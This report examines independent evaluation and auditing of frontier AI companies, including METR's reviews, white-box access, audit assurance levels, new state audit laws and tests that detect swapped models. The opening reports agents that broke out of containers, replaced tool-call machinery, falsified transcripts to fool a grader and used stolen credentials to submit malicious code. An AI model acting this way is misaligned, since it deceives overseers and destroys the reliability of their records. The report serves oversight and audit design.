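In this case, the agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, which investigators usually treat as a reliable record of what an agent did. The falsification was meant to make the grader accept a cheat as a legitimate solution. The agents eventually learned to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that carries out tool calls. The transcript would then show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

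Greenblatt and the METR investigators found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about, and more skilful alterations would be harder to find. The agents showed little sign of trying to change their written reasoning, which made it easier to reconstruct what they had done.

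Many transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had been reset. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited much, but couldn't rule it out.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them as carefully as other critical security systems. Much of the evidence about the summer's incidents depends on such records. When Anthropic ran its safeguards on old transcripts, for example, it assumed they showed what the models had done. There is no sign that those transcripts were altered, but a developer that wants outsiders to rely on its logs should be able to show that its agents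 could not change them.

The investigators' reliance on AI to analyze the transcripts was a further weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no outright lies from Sol but were not confident they would have noticed them. This problem is less likely to affect their counts of agents and messages than their account of the agents' motives.

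As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from its inquiry into Anthropic's own test incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions a signed agreement in September, and METR's later publications about Anthropic cover other subjects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent study by the UK institute, but that study concerned the institute's own test. For the four incidents in Anthropic's tests, the public still relies mostly on Anthropic's account and the one transcript it released.

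### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

During its longest stay inside a company, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

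METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Inside access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential reports. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the confidential version Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under double and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to double.

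Readers can't check METR's conclusion in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

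Anthropic's reason for the redactions is more convincing here than it would be in most reviews, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up AI research could help others do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and a reader can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Letting other experts dispute the interpretation is more useful for ambiguous evidence like this than for clear-cut evidence, where one trusted reader might be enough.

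The same visit also led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The cases compared

METR's standard policy is to take no payment for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of a company's models.

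| Case | Access | Time | Payment | Company's control over the text | Main finding | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, checklist answers, one interview | About ten weeks | No fee, by METR's policy | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing | Risk low; some reasoning possibly overconfident | Some estimates unverified; checklist answers confidential |
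| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, other materials, written answers | Not stated in METR's summary | No fee, by METR's policy | Not stated in METR's summary | Risk very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak; tests possibly affected by evaluation awareness |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, message board, talks with nine researchers | Six days on site | No fee; about $400,000 in API credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the grader worked | Seven agreed questions; some records altered or missing; heavy reliance on AI analysis |
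| Anthropic misalignment section, October 2026 | Confidential report only | "Relatively lightweight" | No fee, by METR's policy | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | No evidence beyond the report |
| Anthropic research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews, confidential risk report | Eleven weeks | No fee; free tokens | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast | Wide uncertainty; no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |

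The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is, because it also depends on how much confidential information the reviewers saw. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October 2026 review, although it had the most formal power over that review and could have stopped it altogether. It redacted far more of the November assessment, but the November team had learned much more that Anthropic wanted to keep confidential than the October reviewers, who had seen one document.

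### Terms for publication

METR published its terms for this kind of work on 14 October 2026. The terms allow METR to disclose whether a company has used its right to redact information, and whether any finding depends significantly on what was redacted.

These terms don't remove the pressure on an investigator who wants to be invited back. At OpenAI, Greenblatt and the METR investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and they paraphrased some of the others.

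A day after METR published its terms, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to let evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company they assess.

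Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The lack of a veto is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. But if a company can redact a report, readers may still get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

Accenture will also have evaluators working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, which it does not do with METR.

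In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI inquiry, Cotra (2026) doubts that confidential checking can work well at this stage. An auditor can verify a claim when everyone agrees on how to measure it. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. An evaluator in this position gives an expert opinion, and if the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards.

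Cotra's argument is strongest for overall judgements, such as whether a risk is low. It applies less to factual questions, such as whether a classifier was on during a test, which a trusted outsider could answer without publishing the logs.

### Access to a model's internals

Even an evaluator who works inside the company may see only what a model writes and does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough for tests of deception, because a model may recognise a test and behave well without saying that it has recognised it. *White-box* access lets an evaluator examine or change the model's internal workings, while *black-box* access only lets them give the model inputs and see its outputs.

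Apollo asks for several kinds of access:

- **Raw reasoning.** The evaluator reads everything the model writes before its answer, instead of a summary.
- **Fine-tuning and reduced safeguards.** The evaluator can train the model further, and can test versions with less safety training.
- **Activations.** These are the numbers inside the model as it works, and researchers can search them for signs that it recognises a test.
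- **Steering.** The evaluator can change the activations to make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test, then see whether it behaves differently.

An earlier experiment by Apollo and OpenAI illustrates why evaluators need to edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's older model o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access can't run this experiment because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

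Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview supports giving evaluators access to a model's activations. The model's text referred to being in a test in 0.8% of cases, but tools that read its activations found signs of this awareness in 6.5%. If those tools are accurate, an evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Hsu and Arnesen found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their behaviour, so Apollo Research goes too far in saying evaluators must assume that awareness of testing always affects black-box results. But the experiments that could settle the question for a new model often need the access Apollo is asking for. Internal readings aren't conclusive either. When Anthropic tried them on Mythos 5, it found only weak hints of doubt about whether the environment was simulated.

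Companies have good reasons to hesitate to give outsiders this access. A model without its safety training, in the hands of someone who can retrain it, is about as sensitive as anything an AI company owns, and each outside organisation with such access is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near-misses and has spent more on security since.

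Confidentiality is a separate problem. Apollo says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on pre-release tests, so each company would be showing its model's internals to an organisation that also works with its competitors.

Apollo Research replies that evaluators could work in protected, isolated environments, and leaves the technical details to future research. The OpenAI inquiry shows roughly what this might look like. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and had to ask its staff for data. This protected OpenAI's systems, but it also made the investigators depend on the company they were investigating to find and supply the evidence.

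Apollo's most practical proposal is *access parity*. If a company's own evaluators used a particular kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else would work as well. Apollo conducts outside evaluations, so it would benefit from the rule. The rule would be fairly easy to apply, because a company that describes a steering experiment in its system card has already shown that the experiment is possible and that it considers the result relevant.

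### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

More access is of limited use if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies respond. It draws 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

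The researchers judged 179 of the findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, but only one led to binding action.

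The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. A study of published findings also misses influence that a review has before it is published. For instance, Anthropic corrected its claim about training pressure before METR's 2025 review appeared, and by then METR had dropped or revised several of its criticisms.

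But an unannounced fix doesn't help customers much, because they can't tell whether the company solved the problem in every product, one product, or only the configuration the evaluator tested. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures that require a company to respond to a finding and someone else to verify the remedy.

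## Audits, standards and the independence of auditors

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports gave readers an expert opinion on whether a risk was low. An audit should give them a narrower and firmer answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gives assurance that an organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

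A test measures how a product behaves. For example, a tester might send a coding agent 300 malicious requests and find that it blocks 297. In a review, an expert reads the developer's account of the test and judges whether the reasoning is sound. In an audit, the auditor takes a specific claim, such as "the product blocks at least 99% of these requests", and decides in advance what standard the evidence must meet. The agent blocked exactly 99% of the requests in the test, but if the standard is 95% confidence, that result supports only a claim that it blocks about 97% or more. The auditor would then have to run more tests or report that the evidence was insufficient.

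An audit therefore needs a defined claim, a standard, sufficient evidence and a stated level of confidence. Of these, AI auditors most often lack the standard. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues know of no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to use this way. For now, auditors often assess a developer against its own safety framework.

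### Checks that fall short of an audit

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose that outsiders check whether developers do what their safety frameworks promise. They call this a review rather than an audit because audits are usually more formal and offer more assurance. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether keeping those promises would keep people safe. A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass a compliance review.

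Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of the review. In the most basic, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would give customers almost no information about a product's safeguards, because an organisation chart doesn't show whether a classifier is running. In the most thorough, the accounting firm and technical experts turn the framework into a list of separate controls and check each one using staff interviews, internal reports, monitoring systems and code. They repeat this every year, and the company delays some releases until it complies in the most important areas.

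AI developers have their own account of what outside assessors are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group of developers, lists three functions:

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the developer's own work. They may re-run its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness.** Outsiders test the model or its safeguards with methods of their own, including attacks.
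- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

METR's reviews of risk reports were mostly confirmation, while the UK institute's tests of other companies' models were closer to robustness testing. Confirmation can show that a developer ran a test properly without showing whether the product resembles what was tested. Even re-running the test is hard, because the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the procedure. An attack on the live product gives more direct evidence about what customers receive. Supplementation adds to the developer's testing without checking it.

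The Forum says its report doesn't cover AI auditing more broadly or compliance with regulations. It describes a process in which developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. That is a reasonable way to buy expertise, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether to trust the developer.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The company may have a well-protected flagship product and a riskier one that the auditor isn't told about. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit rules out such errors. The costs below are their loose estimates, and the dates are what they considered feasible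 as of January 2026, assuming enough investment.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API; classifiers the auditor can turn on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to important systems; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
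| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor can run the same prompts with the classifiers on and off, producing a pair of results that many developers don't publish. But the auditor largely has to rely on the company's statement that customers get the version with the classifiers on. METR had less access than this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, and relied on a single document.

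An AAL-2 auditor checks whether the tested systems are the ones in use. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described and didn't just report the best results. These checks could expose many of the ordinary gaps between test and product, such as an interface that the monitor doesn't cover. Their main weakness is that the auditor examines only a sample of products and could miss a problem in the rest.

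AAL-3 addresses gaps between tests and deployed products that arise later. The auditor monitors releases and safety exceptions as they happen, and a certificate stops being valid when something important changes. Because the auditor has authority over the whole company, it no longer has to assume that a few products represent the rest. Its conclusion still depends on the monitoring equipment working properly.

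At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be lying, for example by showing the auditor one configuration and giving customers another. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms-control treaties. AAL-4 relies partly on cryptographic checks of hardware and records.

The failures discovered in 2026 were mostly the kind AAL-2 is meant to catch. Anthropic hadn't noticed its open internet connection, so it wasn't hiding it. But an honest company can still give an auditor false records if its agents have altered them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

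### One claim through an audit

Suppose a developer says its released coding agent blocks attempts to publish malicious software, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first makes the claim precise. "Released" could mean the main app or every interface that other companies' software uses, and some customers may have an exemption. "Blocks" could mean that a safeguard stops the upload, or only that it raises an alert afterwards. The claim might also cover uploads the user requests but not those the agent decides to make on its own.

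The developer and the auditor agree on a version they can check. In November, on every public plan and interface, the safeguards stopped at least 99% of the agent's attempts to upload malicious code to a public library, before the upload finished. They set the standard at 95% confidence before anyone sees the results. The auditor then asks for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What it could reveal |
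|---|---|---|
| Documents | Every product and interface, with its safeguards; customers with exemptions; incident reports; all earlier test results | A product that nobody tested |
| Configuration logs | The model, prompt and classifier settings in use each day | A safeguard that was off for part of November |
| Traffic logs | The number of sessions served and the number the classifier checked | Sessions that bypass the classifier |
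| Live tests | Ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, and a harmless dummy library | A product that behaves differently from the test version |
| Replayed attacks | Recorded attempts, run through a copy of the safeguards | Attacks that the safeguards miss |
| Samples of real use | Random uploads that the safeguards allowed, and random ones that they blocked | Missed attacks, and harmless uploads that the developer counted as attacks |
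| Interviews | The engineers who can change or override the safeguards | Exceptions that the documents leave out |

Comparing the two traffic counts takes little work and may settle the question. If the agent served 10 million sessions and the classifier checked 9.7 million, 3% went unchecked. If the classifier is the only safeguard against these uploads, and attempts are as common in unchecked sessions as in checked ones, the product can't have blocked more than 97% of attempts, however good the classifier is.

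Live tests are harder to interpret because the agent's safety training will usually make it refuse to write malicious code, so few attempts will reach the safeguard. The auditor can instead run recorded attempts through a copy of the safeguards, then use the ordinary accounts to check that the copy behaves like the product. If the attempts are independent, the auditor needs 299 blocks in a row to support the 99% figure, or 473 attempts in total if one gets through. The auditor should also let the agent continue after a block, in case it finds another way to upload the code.

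Recorded attempts may not resemble the ones that customers' agents make, so the auditor also samples November's traffic. Suppose the safeguards blocked 400 genuine attempts and allowed 20,000 uploads. The auditor reads 1,000 of the allowed uploads, chosen at random, and finds nothing malicious. At 95% confidence, the 20,000 could still include about 60 malicious uploads, in which case the safeguards would have blocked only 87% of attempts (400 of 460). To support a claim of 99%, the auditor has to rule out more than four misses, which means reading about 9,000 uploads without finding a malicious one. AI models could do most of the reading, but the auditor would then have to measure how often they miss malicious code.

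If all the evidence supports the claim, the auditor can report moderate assurance that it was true of the listed products in November. The report should state what the auditor didn't examine and which changes would make the conclusion out of date. An auditor who never got the traffic counts couldn't honestly reach this conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count it against a company when it withholds evidence without a good reason.

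The summary of AAL-2 lists samples of training and testing logs among the usual forms of access, but not customer traffic. So an auditor checking a claim about a released product would need to negotiate for traffic records at the start.

### What companies have promised and what laws require

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

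By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies can hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards testable, but a firm that helps write a standard is less independent when it later audits the company against that standard. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

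Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves out who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. The criticism is still fair, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

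Brundage and colleagues propose a standards body to fill this gap. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes auditing standards, certifies auditors, inspects their work and can withdraw their credentials. The government would have final approval of its standards. A narrower standard for evaluators, AEF-1, already exists. It requires them to disclose possible conflicts of interest and protects their freedom to choose their methods.

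Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to developers that make the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each failure. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit is a violation of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost, and $3 million for each later one.

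An Illinois audit wouldn't necessarily cover a claim like the one about malicious uploads. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires a developer to follow its own framework for catastrophic risks. The auditor has a reason to check a safeguard only if the developer promises in that framework that the safeguard runs on every product.

The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. In September 2026, however, California enacted two laws about auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems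 a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI supported both laws.

Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones. Cooley reports that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. A rule like this suits AI products better than an annual audit alone, because their safeguards can change at any time.

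### Who pays the auditor

Under both the accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, which may go easy on the developer to keep its business. Brundage and colleagues say a fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps but isn't enough, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. Letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

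Illinois bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would also keep auditing separate from consulting and stop an audit firm from depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit on fees from one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay under that limit. A large accounting firm could easily stay under it, but would probably have to hire the specialists to do much of the work.

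A better solution would be to take payment out of the developer's control, as Brundage and colleagues require from AAL-3 upwards. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. A legislature could fund audits in the same way and have the agency assign the auditors. Auditors would still face some pressure without the developer's fee. METR, for example, takes no payment for its assessments but still depends on companies for access.

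### Too few auditors, and audits that go out of date

Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Frontier Model Forum said more mildly in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which are much better established for accounts and internal controls than for AI safety. California doesn't have to open its register until a year after the Illinois requirement begins.

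The shortage may be less serious than it sounds, because much of the work is familiar. In the coding agent example, any competent security auditor could compare the traffic counts and check the configuration history. The replayed attacks require people who understand AI agents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the difficult parts. Only a few companies need auditing at first, and Illinois has given them until 2028. But if specialists are scarce, an audit firm may do only the familiar checks well, and customers might not notice.

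Audits can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 during 2026, so the model in an annual audit report may no longer be on sale when the report comes out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automatic monitoring would track the settings that change fastest. Desai describes a smaller step in this direction, a new service for AI agents that combines an established type of security audit with technical tests that the auditors repeat every quarter.

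These arrangements depend on deciding which changes matter. A certificate that lapses with every new system prompt won't last a week, but one that lapses only with a new model lets the developer weaken a classifier and stay certified. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. For a claim about blocking, auditors could use a fairly simple one and replay the attacks again whenever the classifier, its settings or the model changes.

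### Evaluators' ties to the industry

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would also like a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors. Where this would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction. This compromise is sensible as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

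Potential auditors have also written much of the case for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company, whose certification is part of the service that Desai describes. METR staff also helped write the paper on compliance reviews, which lists METR among the possible reviewers. The law firms Cooley and Skadden (Levi works at Skadden) advise companies on complying with laws like the one in Illinois. Such ties are hard to avoid in a young field, and the arguments deserve an answer whoever makes them. But the closest scrutiny should go to the parts that would bring the writers business, such as who should qualify as an auditor and how often audits should happen.

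### Whom an audit protects

An audit can be more useful to the developer than to the public. Brundage and colleagues list legal clarity as one benefit to developers, and mention that the findings may support a company in court. Cooley tells companies that audits can lower the risk of inquiries by regulators. If an auditor examines one safe product, or checks only that the company has the right documents, customers may take a favourable report as approval of everything the company sells.

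The best reply to this objection is Cooley's warning that an audit can also hurt a company. The report may show regulators where the company's practice differs from its policy, and it may become evidence in a lawsuit. Cooley therefore advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit process. Whether this benefits the public will depend partly on how much of the evidence companies can keep confidential in this way.

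The Illinois publication rules help because a developer can't withhold a bad report entirely. But the developer publishes a redacted version, so readers need to know at least which products the auditor examined, what was left out, and whether any conclusion depends on the redacted passages. Without the list of products, customers can't tell whether the audit covered the product they use.

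## Checking that the product served is the one that was tested

An audit report can describe a version of a product that customers no longer receive. Developers often test a version from shortly before release, and they can later change the system prompt, the filters or the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training). Customers may also reach the model through another company, which has its own reasons to change it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely (*quantization*), or limiting how much the model can reason.

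### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. But Meta released a different version from the one that earned the score. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the customised version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

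A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores, Neowin reports. Meta had disclosed in its launch statement, which Willison reproduces, that the score came from "an experimental chat version", but people who saw only the ranking would have missed this. LMArena changed its policies and tested the released version.

The leaderboard measures what people like, so the episode doesn't show that Maverick was unsafe. But a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test, and it would be harder to discover. LMArena could run the released Maverick because anyone can download it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6 Astra.

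### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use statistics to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Their test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from the provider, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token.
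3. The program calculates whether answers from one source agree with each other more than they agree with answers from the other source.
4. The tester repeats the calculation using only the trusted copy, to learn how big a difference chance can produce. If the provider's difference is bigger than 95% of these, the tester concludes that the models differ.

An honest provider therefore fails the test 5% of the time. In simulations, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power (detection rate) of 77.4%. When one model replaced another, power was 100%, except between related Llama models, where it could be as low as 75%.

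Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for under $1 each, and 11 failed. Chance alone would produce one or two failures among 31, so most of the 11 probably differed from Meta's published weights. The test can't show whether a provider was saving money or had made a mistake in its settings.

A provider that swaps models only occasionally is harder to catch. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for providers that answer 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The test calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate choices, such as a setting that makes the wording more random, tend to shift these scores for all the answers together. The test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

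With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had a median power (the chance of detecting a substitution) of 99% across 16 combinations of substitute model and settings, and a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, with the same number of requests and the same allowance for honest variation, had no power. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one of the 16 combinations, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. A developer that tests one version and sells a closely related one might be just as hard to catch.

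*API-TAIL* also treats a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation. This makes sense for catching fraud but is a drawback for safety, because the test isn't designed to detect whether somebody has removed a safety instruction. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts an altered prompt as a deviation, along with quantization, retraining and replacement, but its result doesn't show which of these happened.

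These tests all need something to compare the product with. *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Gao and colleagues' method can instead compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator with early access to a closed model could save a few hundred answers and compare them with the product's answers after launch. This would take few resources, though the settings and system prompt would have to match.

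Providers can also cheat on the check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the model it claims to serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's on two benchmarks. It warns that passing such a test doesn't certify a provider, because the result covers only the samples tested.

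### Secure hardware

A customer can also ask for evidence from the computer running the model. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter what runs there. The processor computes a *hash* of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the software. The processor then signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer.

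*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives three checks for the recipient of the report. The signature must be valid, the hash must match software the recipient trusts, and the report must include a fresh random number so that the provider can't reuse an old report. Because a large model runs on several chips, the customer checks reports from both the main processor and the graphics chips, which encrypt the links between them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

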